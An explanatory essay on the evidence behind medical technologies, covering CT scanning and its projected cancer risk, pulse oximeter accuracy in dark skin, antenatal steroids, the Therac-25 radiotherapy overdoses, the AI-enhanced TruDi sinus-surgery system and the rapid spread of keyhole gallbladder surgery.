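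Researchers had mostly studied accuracy. In most of the published studies, head scans gave the right diagnosis in 80 to 100% of patients. Many of these studies compared the scans only with other tests or the later course of the illness. One that compared them with autopsies found full agreement in 55% of patients and partial agreement in another 33%. A third of the abnormalities seen at autopsy were too small for the scanner to show, and another third were large enough but did not appear on the images. Other existing tests probably would not have shown them either.

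Much less was known about whether a scan changed treatment or improved health. In one study, researchers interviewed doctors before and after scans of 194 patients and found that 19% of the treatment plans changed, or 15% after leaving out patients who died soon afterwards. A study of stroke patients found no change in treatment. At a London hospital, the share of head-injury patients who had exploratory surgery fell from 33% to 2% in the year after the scanner arrived, but deaths did not fall. Nobody had checked that the patients in the two years were comparable.

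The CT scanner's clearest benefit was that it replaced a worse test. To look for brain tumours, doctors had sometimes used pneumoencephalography, in which they injected air into the spinal canal so that it rose into the spaces inside the brain and showed up on an X-ray. The test was painful, required 4 to 10 days in hospital and occasionally killed the patient. Several hospitals cut their use of it by 20 to 75% once they had a scanner. Patients who avoided the test were clearly better off, even without a trial to show that the scan changed their treatment.

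Doctors ordered far more CT scans than they needed to replace older tests. In one study of several institutions, half of all head scans found nothing abnormal, and in some places 80 to 90% found nothing. Doctors often ordered scans for headaches, but these rarely found anything when the physical examination was normal. A negative scan can still be useful because it may rule out a tumour, but the case for scanning patients with a headache and a normal examination was much weaker than the case for replacing pneumoencephalography.

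Abrams and McNeil (1978), in *Computed tomography cost and efficacy implications*, called long-term outcome the most important criterion for judging CT but said that measuring it would take many years of carefully controlled studies. In the meantime, they suggested asking whether CT gave new information, changed treatment plans or made other procedures safer.

By 1981 the congressional office, whose new study Banta co-directed, had little doubt that CT was a remarkably useful addition to medicine. It was now concerned with the appropriate use of medical technology in general.

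Victor Fuchs and Harold Sox gave 225 general internists a list of 30 medical innovations and asked them to choose the five to seven whose absence would harm their patients most. CT and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), listed as one item, came first, according to AuntMinnie's *Internists find MRI and CT most important innovations* (2001). This is good evidence that doctors value CT scanners but weaker evidence that the scanners improve health, since doctors had been keen on the fetal monitor too.

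*CT scanning and questions about benefit versus risk* (McCollough and Millman, 2025) lists several later studies that give firmer support for CT. Among almost 12,000 patients who had their appendix removed, about 10% of those examined by ultrasound had surgery they did not need, compared with 2.5% of those who had CT. In emergency departments, CT changed the diagnosis and care of 20 to 50% of the patients studied. A randomised trial of smokers and former smokers found 20% fewer lung cancer deaths with low-dose CT screening than with chest X-rays. In a study of 92,800 people with blunt injuries, 14.1% of those who had CT died, compared with 22.6% of the others, but this difference may overstate the benefit of CT, because surgeons tend to take the most unstable patients straight to the operating theatre.

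### The radiation estimate and its critics

The 1978 study for Congress noted that CT exposed patients to significant doses of radiation but called it relatively safe, partly because a head scan appeared to be less risky than the tests it was replacing. That comparison was fair for patients who would otherwise have had one of the older tests, but it left out the many people who would not have had those tests before CT existed.

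By 2023 Americans were having 93 million CT scans a year. In *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025) projected that one year's scans would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or roughly one for every 900 scans. If the number of scans and their doses stayed the same, CT could eventually account for about 5% of new cancer diagnoses, close to the share linked to alcohol.

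No one can count these cancers directly, because they look like any others and may appear decades later, so Smith-Bindman's team estimated the number. The researchers used the machine settings and body sizes from about 121,000 real scans to simulate how much radiation reached each of 18 organs. They multiplied those doses by published estimates of cancer risk, drawn mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, and then scaled the results up to the whole country. They left out scans in the last year of life, about a tenth of the total, because those patients would not live long enough to develop a cancer from the scan.

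The projected risk is highest for babies, at about 20 cancers per 1,000 scans in girls under one year old, compared with 2 per 1,000 in girls aged 15 to 17. But adults have so many more scans that they account for about 90% of the projected cancers.

A 2009 analysis estimated that the CT scans done in 2007 would cause about 29,000 cancers. The new estimate is more than three times as high, though the number of scans rose by only about a third. Much of the remaining increase comes from higher dose estimates. The earlier study relied on surveys and standard protocols, and it had no data on how often staff scanned the same area more than once in a single examination, which happened in 28.5% of the examinations in the new study.

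McCollough and Millman object that the model assumes CT causes cancer and does not prove it. The risk estimates come from people who generally received much higher doses, and extrapolating downwards from them is uncertain. They also argue that patients who need CT are often too ill to live until a cancer could develop. In one study they cite, only half of the patients who had multiple scans were alive two years later. Many of those who receive high doses already have cancer. (McCollough's institution receives a research grant from Siemens Healthineers, a maker of scanners, which she declares as unrelated to the article.)

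The objection about life expectancy is sound, and Smith-Bindman and colleagues concede that their figure may be too high because of it. Leaving out scans from the last year of life only partly corrects for this. But they also assumed that radiation does less harm per unit at low doses than at high ones, and several reviews suggest that this understates the harm. Their range of 80,000 to 127,000 cancers comes from varying the organ doses by 20% and doesn't cover every uncertainty in the risk model.

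There is also some direct evidence from large studies that followed children after CT and found more leukaemia and brain tumours. For every 10,000 children scanned today, one or two might develop a blood cancer caused by the radiation within 12 years, according to *Balancing patients’ benefits and risks in computed tomography*, a viewpoint from European radiologists. Some of the children studied may have been scanned because they were already at higher risk, so the studies do not prove that CT caused the extra cancers. Nobody has comparable direct estimates for adults.

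The dispute over the scan's risk hardly matters for a patient with a serious head injury, because the benefit far exceeds even the higher estimate. It matters more for someone with an ordinary headache, or for a patient whose abdomen is scanned twice when one scan would do. Smith-Bindman's team says that single scans could often replace repeated ones without any loss of accuracy, a change hospitals could have made decades ago.

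### How a pulse oximeter measures oxygen

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in a patient's arteries is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much passes through. Haemoglobin that carries oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than haemoglobin that does not. Skin, bone and veins absorb a nearly constant amount of light, but each heartbeat sends in fresh arterial blood and briefly raises the absorption. The oximeter uses only this pulsing part of the signal. It converts the ratio of the red and infrared changes into a percentage, using a scale the maker set by comparing readings with measurements of arterial blood.

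In critically ill patients with a true oxygen level of 90% or more, pulse oximeter readings differ from blood measurements by less than 2 percentage points on average, according to *Pulse oximetry* (Jubran, 2015). The readings are less accurate below 90%, and movement, cold hands and nail polish can also affect them.

Before oximeters, anaesthetists detected low oxygen by noticing that a patient was turning blue or by sending a blood sample to the laboratory. In 1986 Harvard's teaching hospitals published minimum standards for monitoring patients under anaesthesia. The standards required an anaesthetist to stay in the room and continuously monitor breathing and circulation, and they listed oximetry among the acceptable methods. In October of that year the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards that encouraged oximetry. The society required it from 1990, before anyone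 had finished a large trial of the device.

### The Danish trial

In *Randomized evaluation of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients. I*, Moller, Pedersen and colleagues (1993) noted that oximetry was already widely used, although few data showed that it improved outcomes. They randomly assigned surgical patients in Denmark to monitoring with or without an oximeter in both the operating theatre and the recovery room.

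Staff detected low oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with an oximeter and in 0.4% of the others. Low oxygen was presumably about as common in both groups, so staff without the device probably missed most episodes. Anaesthetists changed the treatment of up to 17% of the monitored patients at least once because of the readings. Fewer monitored patients showed signs that the heart muscle was short of blood, but both groups had similar rates of complications after surgery and deaths in hospital.

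Perhaps most of the extra episodes were short and harmless. Oximeters may also have prevented a few disasters, too few for the trial to detect. Jubran cites a calculation that the trial would have needed 23 times as many patients, nearly half a million, to show a reduction in complications. Most of the anaesthetists who took part had made up their minds anyway, and 94% found the device helpful.

Supporters of oximetry could also point to a steep fall in deaths from anaesthesia in rich countries. John Eichhorn, who led the work on the Harvard standards, reported in 1989 that anaesthesia had caused ten serious accidents among roughly 757,000 relatively healthy patients at Harvard's hospitals before the standards came in, and one among 244,000 afterwards. At the earlier rate the second group would have had about three, so the drop could easily be due to chance. The hospitals had also changed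 several practices at once. Elsewhere, anaesthetists were getting better drugs, better training and monitors that measured carbon dioxide in the breath, which can reveal a misplaced breathing tube sooner than an oximeter can.

*Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, a cost-effectiveness analysis, makes the same objection to before-and-after studies in general. It also cites a systematic review of randomised trials, which found that oximetry reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33 to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths.

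The evidence for the pulse oximeter is much like the evidence for the fetal monitor. Trials found that both devices improved an intermediate result, but did not show that either reduced deaths. The devices differ mainly in what happens after an alarm. When an oximeter shows falling oxygen, the anaesthetist can check the breathing tube or give more oxygen within seconds, and a false alarm does little harm. A false alarm from a fetal monitor can lead to a caesarean. It was therefore reasonable to adopt the oximeter on weaker evidence than a fetal monitor should require, even if nobody can say how many of the lives saved in those years were due to it.

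### Readings that were too high in dark skin

In 1990 Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin tested oximeters on patients on ventilators. They wanted to know what reading a doctor should aim for to be sure a patient was getting enough oxygen. A target of 92% was reliable for White patients but not for Black patients, because their oximeter readings were sometimes reassuring when their blood was seriously short of oxygen.

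The finding was published but had little effect on practice. Jubran's own review 25 years later recommends the 92% target specifically for White patients and lists skin pigmentation among a dozen or so possible sources of error, along with nail polish and anaemia. It gives no figures for the size of the problem.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors relied on oximeter readings to decide who needed oxygen or a hospital bed. In December 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, a range that would worry few doctors, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. A patient whose low oxygen was missed might wait longer for treatment or go home too soon.

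An oximeter can be accurate on average and still give wrong readings for some patients. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light, and manufacturers had calibrated and tested their devices largely on people with light skin. In 2013 the FDA recommended testing on at least ten healthy volunteers, only two of whom had to have dark skin. The Danish trial was unlikely to reveal the problem either, because few surgical patients in Denmark at the time would have had dark skin.

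In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance asking makers to test oximeters on at least 150 people, at least a quarter of them in each of three bands of skin tone from light to dark. The draft covers oximeters for medical use but not those sold as general wellness products. FDA guidance is a recommendation, so even a final version would not bind makers as a regulation would.

Makers could have properly tested the oximeter on volunteers with dark skin with very little delay, whereas a trial of half a million patients would have delayed it for years. They could have run the volunteer test at any time after 1990 while hospitals went on using the device.

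### Steroids before premature birth: the cost of waiting

Babies born too early often die because their lungs are not ready to breathe air. Steroid injections given to the mother before birth help the baby's lungs mature. In 1972 Graham Liggins and Ross Howie reported a randomised trial of this treatment in Auckland, New Zealand, with 282 women who were likely to give birth early. In the treated group, 3.2% of the babies died soon after birth, compared with 15.0% in the control group.

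Most obstetricians did not adopt the treatment. Other researchers repeated the trial over the next two decades, but many of their studies were too small to be convincing on their own, and nobody combined the results thoroughly until the end of the 1980s. In the early 1990s, fewer than a fifth of American women who gave birth to very small premature babies had received the steroids. A National Institutes of Health panel recommended them in 1994, and their use then rose quickly.

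The delay did a lot of harm because the treatment was cheap and the condition common. Suppose steroids save three of every 100 premature babies, a much smaller benefit than the Auckland trial found. A hospital that delivers 100 such babies a year and waits 20 years will lose 60 who could have lived. These deaths are harder to see than the harm from a bad treatment, because no one can tell which babies the injection would have saved, so nobody sues over them or writes about them in the newspapers.

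Obstetricians had some reason to be careful in 1972. The FDA had acted against stilbestrol, another hormone given in pregnancy, only the year before. A single trial can also mislead, but that was a reason to repeat it quickly on a large scale, and it hardly justified leaving the question open for 20 years.

The steroid case gives little support to using untested tools, though people who want faster adoption sometimes cite it. Steroids had passed a randomised trial before most doctors had heard of the treatment, and babies died because the profession was slow to act on the result. The case better supports Thomas Chalmers's advice to randomise the first patients, as Liggins and Howie did. Randomising also helped with the fear of delayed harm, because thirty years later researchers could trace many of the babies from the Auckland trial and compare the two groups as adults. They found little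 difference in the groups' health.

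## Therac-25 and TruDi: new software in machines that were already trusted

New technology often reaches a hospital as a new model of a familiar machine, or as an update to one already in use. Staff tend to trust it because the earlier version worked well, even if the maker has changed the part that kept patients safe. This happened in the 1980s with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses. Something similar may have happened since 2021 with TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, but the evidence is much weaker.

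*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the machine's history from lawsuits, letters and government files. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how the maker wrote and tested the software, so they had to infer much of this.

### Old code without the old safeguards

A medical linear accelerator produces a beam of electrons to destroy tumours. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration before the electrons enter the patient. For deeper ones, the beam strikes a target to produce X-rays, which pass through a cone-shaped filter that evens them out. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that the filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current that electron treatment does. A machine that offers both treatments must therefore never fire the stronger beam without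 the filter in place.

The Therac-25 carried the equipment for each treatment on a turntable. One position put the electron equipment in the beam's path, and another put the X-ray target and filter there. In the third position, staff used a mirror and a light to line up the patient, and the machine was not supposed to fire.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, had built two earlier machines with a French partner, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20 produced both X-rays and electron beams. Both were older CGR machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their hardware interlocks, which physically stop the beam if something is wrong. AECL designed the Therac-25 on its own and built it around the computer. It used software for many of the interlocks' functions and left out some of the old hardware.

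AECL's programmers based the Therac-25's software on the Therac-6 code and reused routines from the Therac-20 for electron treatment. The company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines.

Those routines contained a fault that the Therac-20's interlocks had been hiding. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it, and then ran normally for months. After the Therac-25 accidents, he found that the students were editing the settings in unusual ways, and that certain sequences triggered the same fault that had injured Therac-25 patients. On the Therac-20, a protective circuit blocked the beam, so the fault was only a nuisance.

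The Therac-20 earned its good record with software and interlocks working together, so that record was little evidence of how the software would perform alone. The FDA asked AECL only for a 510(k) premarket notification. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. Hospitals began using them in 1983, apparently without incident until mid-1985.

### Six overdoses, 1985 to 1987

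Radiotherapists at the time measured doses in rads. A typical single treatment was about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill.

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, was having radiotherapy after breast cancer surgery when she felt intense heat. She told the technician that the machine had burned her, but the technician said that was not possible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. Her doctors had never seen an overdose of that size and kept sending her back for more treatment on the same machine. She eventually lost her breast and the use of her arm.

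The second overdose came on 26 July in Hamilton, Ontario. The machine stopped after five seconds and displayed “no dose”, so the operator pressed the P key to proceed, as operators usually did. This happened four times before the machine locked. The patient, a 40-year-old woman with cervical cancer, had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. She died of the cancer in November, but the overdose had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement if she had lived.

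In December 1985, a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment. The staff learned that she slept with a heating pad, so they X-rayed it, but its wires did not match the stripes. They recorded the cause as unknown. Surgeons later repaired the damage, and she survived with scarring and a minor disability.

The fourth patient was a man in Tyler, Texas, who came in on 21 March 1986 for 180 rads to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, changed it to "e" for electron, and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the one she had requested, so she pressed P. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later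 simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He lost the use of both legs and one arm, and died five months later.

On 11 April the same operator made the same correction while treating another man for skin cancer on his face. The machine again stopped with Malfunction 54. The patient died three weeks later, and the autopsy showed a severe radiation injury to his brain.

The last overdose took place on 17 January 1987, again in Yakima. The doctors had prescribed 86 rads in total, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, but he died in April from complications of the overdose.

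Operators pressed P readily because the Therac-25 stopped so often. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. One operator testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. The display was also misleading, because the intense beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose and they gave a low reading.

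### The two software faults

The Therac-25's computer ran several tasks at once, and they exchanged information through shared variables. In the Tyler accidents, two of the tasks ended up using different settings.

Once the operator had typed "x" and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen, the program treated the prescription as complete. One task loaded the preset values for an X-ray beam and began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. The task was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but it checked only while a marker was switched on, and the program switched the marker off after the first of several short delays. The task missed any correction made after that.

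The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e", and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. A second task, which controlled the turntable, read the new setting and moved the electron equipment into place. But the first task kept the X-ray values, so the machine fired a beam of X-ray strength with no X-ray target or filter in the way. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the program had no check to catch the mismatch.

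Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. A slow typist would not have triggered it, but the Tyler operator had become fast with practice. AECL had also made data entry quicker before it installed the first machine. Operators had complained that typing in a treatment took too long, so the company let them copy existing values by pressing the return key.

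The second Yakima accident involved a counter that was too small. Before each treatment, the program ran a set-up test several hundred times while it waited for the machine to be ready. Each run added 1 to a variable called Class3. Another routine checked the position of the turntable unless Class3 was zero.

Class3 was stored in one byte, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th run it went from 255 back to 0. The Yakima operator had turned the table to the mirror position to line up the patient, then gave the "set" command at the exact moment Class3 reached zero. The program did not detect that the mirror was still in place and turned on the full beam. AECL fixed the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every run.

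Nobody knows which faults caused the first three overdoses. An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second one in Yakima.

### What AECL told hospitals

AECL assured hospitals again and again that the machine was safe. The table sets its main assurances beside the evidence at the time.

| Date | AECL's assurance | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | A safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. | The analysis left out programming errors and gave no basis for either number. |
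| 1985, after the Marietta overdose | Engineers told the hospital's physicist that the machine could not fire an electron beam without spreading it properly. | The patient had complained of a burn as soon as the technician came in. |
| September 1985 | AECL claimed that changes to the turntable switches had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times. | Its engineers had not managed to reproduce the Hamilton fault. |
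| February 1986 | A letter to Yakima ruled out both the machine and the operator as causes of the burn, and mentioned that there had apparently been no similar injuries. | AECL had investigated the Hamilton overdose and, according to an FDA memo, had known of the Marietta lawsuit since November. |
| March 1986 | An engineer told the Tyler hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. Its physicist recalled AECL staff saying that they knew of no overexposures. | AECL also had the complaint from Yakima. |
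| September 1986 | AECL told the FDA that its planned corrections virtually eliminated the possibility of lethal doses like those at Tyler. | AECL had no single test plan for the software, and nobody had yet found the fault in the counter. |

The 1983 analysis assumed that testing had already reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It considered only computer failures caused by things like a faulty part or electrical interference, but the Therac-25's computer was correctly carrying out faulty instructions.

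The claim of five orders of magnitude has a similar weakness. Leveson and Turner suggest that it may have come from the typical failure rate, about 1 in 100,000, of the small switches that sensed the turntable's position. After the repair, the machine could tolerate the failure of one switch, which might make it look 100,000 times safer. That would be true only if switch failures were the only source of risk. If software faults had caused even half of the risk, perfect switches could at best have halved it.

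Some of the people who gave these assurances may have believed them. AECL told the FDA that it first heard of the Marietta injury in March 1986, when it received the lawsuit. FDA investigators noted that the company had no system for following up reports of suspected accidents, so an employee who answered one hospital may not have known about a complaint from another.

Hospitals had several reasons to accept what AECL told them. The physicist at Yakima later said the staff had not suspected an overdose in 1985 because AECL had just installed extra safety devices and claimed that the machine was now much safer. The staff could not investigate the software themselves, and AECL had told them that nobody else had the problem. The law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the FDA. AECL wrote to four American users after the Hamilton accident and asked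 them to check the turntable by eye, but it did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

Experience also made the machine seem safe. Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on it over two years before the first accident there, and the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. Leveson thinks AECL confused reliability with safety. A program can run correctly almost every time and still be dangerous if its rare failures are fatal and nothing else stops them. In a 1987 report, the medical physicist J. A. Rawlinson wrote that his profession had relied on the makers' long experience and the excellent record of earlier accelerators, and had perhaps been “spoiled by this success”.

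The Hamilton clinic and Canada's radiation protection bureau did not defer to AECL. The clinic hired a consultant, who recommended in September 1985 that a device independent of the computer verify the turntable's position. The bureau asked for the same thing in November, and also wanted the machine to lock after a dose-rate malfunction so that operators could not simply press P to continue. AECL reduced the number of retries from five to three but did not install the independent device.

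### How Tyler reproduced the fault and users organised

After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce a Malfunction 54. They suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock. An independent engineering firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found the machine correctly calibrated. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, and the second accident happened four days later.

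This time Hager took the machine out of service at once and investigated it himself. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the two of them repeated her steps until the message came up again. They found that it appeared only if she made the correction quickly. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. He then measured the dose, which was above 4,000 rads.

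AECL had designed the machine and had the source code, but it called the next day to say that its engineers could not reproduce the error. They learned from Hager, a customer, that they had to type faster. They then produced a similar malfunction on their own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger, and declared the Therac-25 defective on 2 May 1986. It then spent more than a year trying to get adequate corrections and test results from the company. AECL had still not installed its first set of changes at Yakima when the last overdose occurred there.

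Hospitals meanwhile formed a user group, which first met at a conference of medical physicists. They complained that AECL was not giving them complete information. Some had already added their own safety devices, including an interlock in Vancouver that AECL called redundant. AECL's quality assurance manager told one meeting that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When users questioned him, he clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The users asked to see the source code, but AECL refused.

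In February 1987, after the second Yakima accident, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. A hospital could still use it, with extreme caution, if a patient's need outweighed the risk. In March, the users, AECL and the regulators met and agreed in one day on what to change. The corrections now included the independent turntable check that Hamilton's consultant had asked for in 1985 and a circuit that cut off the beam after a single abnormal pulse. FDA official Ed Miller wrote that he could not be certain that every software problem had been found, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

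Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing individual bugs could not have made the Therac-25 safe, because there is always another bug. They wanted protection that would work even when the software failed. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### Machine learning in a sinus-surgery system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Before the operation, staff load a CT or MRI scan and match it to the patient's anatomy. A pad then creates a magnetic field that a sensor in the instrument's tip detects, and the system displays the tip's position on the scan. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched the system in 2018.

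In September 2021, Acclarent (2021) announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. In machine learning, a program learns patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. The new TruSeg feature automatically labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan, so that the system can warn a surgeon who gets close to them. TruPath, the other new feature, calculates the shortest path to a target without crossing bone.

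Acclarent's president called the new software “a leap forward” and praised TruDi's “consistent accuracy”. The announcement supports this statement by citing instructions for use dated November 2018, almost three years before the AI features went on sale. It also quotes an enthusiastic surgeon who, according to a footnote, was a paid consultant to the company.

The FDA cleared version 2 of TruDi in January 2020. According to agency records republished by the consultancy Innolitics, the company showed that version 2 was substantially equivalent to its own earlier system and to a competitor's. The earlier system had itself been compared with another navigation system, according to the same records. In July 2023, the FDA cleared version 3 as equivalent to version 2, 28 days after receiving the application. Because the company compared version 3 directly with version 2, the 2021 AI features may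 have gone on sale under the 2020 clearance.

To test version 3, the company compared the positions TruDi displayed with those from a highly accurate robot, and also simulated a complete procedure. The average error in the simulation was 1.2 millimetres, against 1.1 for version 2. The FDA did not ask for data from patients. Innolitics' copy of the summary lists manual editing of the labelled structures and a 3D view of the path as software enhancements, along with an optional touchpad mouse. It does not mention machine learning or give a figure for how accurately the software labels anatomy or plans a path.

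Comparing a new device with an older one works best for features they share. Both versions of TruDi track an instrument, so the company could measure whether the new one tracked it equally well. An older device without AI has no automatic labels to compare with those of the new one.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) quotes Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation, who says that makers of AI devices satisfy the FDA by citing earlier devices that had no AI. He considers this inadequate. The US health department replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product. But the agency has lost staff who could examine these devices. Former and current employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025.

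Hospitals may not know that a device contains AI. The FDA publishes a list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, but compiles it mainly by looking for AI terms in clearance summaries and device classifications, so it can miss products whose documents do not use those terms.

### What the injury reports can show

The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before the 2021 update, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other problems after the update. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Fluid from around the brain leaked through one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had shown the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument.

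These reports are unconfirmed and may lack details, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The agency warns that the reports can't establish what caused an injury. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says they show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link with TruDi or its AI.

Reports rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, roughly a ninefold increase in the yearly number. But Reuters had no count of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. New users could also have raised the rate, since surgeons tend to injure more patients while they are learning a device. Publicity about a problem may also prompt people to report it.

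It is also hard to attribute a wrong location to the AI. As Acclarent describes them, TruSeg and TruPath label the scan and plan a route. Magnetic tracking, which TruDi had before 2021, locates the instrument. The error could come from the tracking, from a poor match between the scan and the patient, or from a fault elsewhere in the software.

At least one software fault did affect the displayed location. In September 2023, Acclarent told hospitals to stop using certain curettes (scraping instruments) with TruDi until they had installed a new version of the software. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that the screen could show the tip of the curette in the wrong place, with a risk of damage to the skull base or the patient's sight. The recall covered 141 systems, and the FDA gave the cause as a “software design change”. The FDA did not state in the recall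 record whether AI was involved. A hospital could not have learned from TruDi's earlier record that a software change had made a basic function unreliable with these curettes.

Reports about other AI devices also need careful reading. Reuters found 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list, but only some of them, at least 115, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports described Medtronic heart monitors allegedly failing to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 itself and concluded that its device had missed only one such event, but it declined to explain every case in full.

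Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because someone has identified a problem. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, and 43% of those came within a year of the device's authorisation. Reuters reports that this is about twice the rate for all FDA-authorised devices under similar rules. Such early recalls suggest that makers could have found some of these faults before selling the devices.

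The two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in June 2022, and her suit alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon, who injured her carotid artery. Donna Fernihough also suffered a carotid injury during a similar operation in May 2023. Her suit alleges that Acclarent added AI as a marketing tool and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

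The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about the device. He had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent by 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi. Fernihough claims in the suit that the surgeon warned the company about unresolved problems before the AI launch, but Reuters could not establish whether he did. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

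Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. In June 2024 a Texas appeals court ordered a trial court to withdraw an order it had granted to Ralph (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). Both lawsuits were still under way in February 2026. If either goes to trial, experts may be able to examine the software and the records of the operations, which would be much better evidence than the reports to the FDA.

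## Keyhole and robotic surgery: adoption driven by competition and patient demand

Surgeons, unlike the makers of medical devices, do not have to go to the FDA before they introduce a new method, and keyhole surgery shows how fast they can adopt one. In keyhole surgery, also called laparoscopic or minimally invasive surgery, the surgeon works through a few small cuts with long, thin instruments and watches a screen showing the picture from a miniature camera. American surgeons began removing gallbladders this way in 1988, and within four years it was their usual method.

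### Gallbladder removal, 1988 to 1992

The gallbladder stores bile, and stones in it can cause severe pain. About 600,000 Americans had their gallbladders removed in 1991. Surgeons had long removed the organ through a large cut in the abdomen, and patients typically spent five days in hospital and then three to six weeks recovering. After the keyhole operation, they usually went home in a day or two and recovered in a week or two, according to *Gallstones and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (1992), a statement by a National Institutes of Health expert panel.

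The German surgeon Erich Mühe performed the first reported keyhole gallbladder removal in 1985, and French surgeons developed a video-assisted version from 1987. Surgeons in the United States used the keyhole method for perhaps 2 to 5% of gallbladder removals in 1990 and about 80% by 1992. Anwar and Pappas (2026), in *A History of Cholecystectomy*, know of no precedent in surgery for such rapid adoption.

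Chung and Broughan (1992), in *The phenomenal growth of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, attributed the rapid spread of keyhole gallbladder removal mainly to patient demand. *The Development of Laparoscopy* recounts that a television talk show publicised the technique and that the training courses that followed soon filled up. Instrument makers stood to gain from these courses, because surgeons who learned the operation would need the equipment. By September 1992 more than 15,000 surgeons had received some training. Most took courses of one to three days and then returned to their own hospitals without structured supervision, according to *The Revolution in Surgery That Saves Millions of Lives*.

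Surgeons also feared losing patients to competitors. Gallbladder removal was general surgeons' most common operation, so those who could not offer the new version stood to lose much of their practice. Yet in a survey that Anwar and Pappas cite, most surgeons said they adopted the operation mainly for its perceived clinical advantages and to keep up to date. Surgeons may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they worried about income, but they could have sincerely believed in the operation and also known that patients would leave if they did not offer it.

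Competition between practitioners can also hold a good method back. In *Adoption of new surgical technology* (Wilson, 2006), a neurosurgeon describes how this happened when other specialists learned to seal bulging arteries in the brain by threading a coil up through the blood vessels. Family doctors traditionally sent these patients to neurosurgeons, who passed on only those for whom open surgery was too dangerous and publicised the coil's early failures. The method took more than a decade to spread, and a large randomised trial with favourable results helped it do so.

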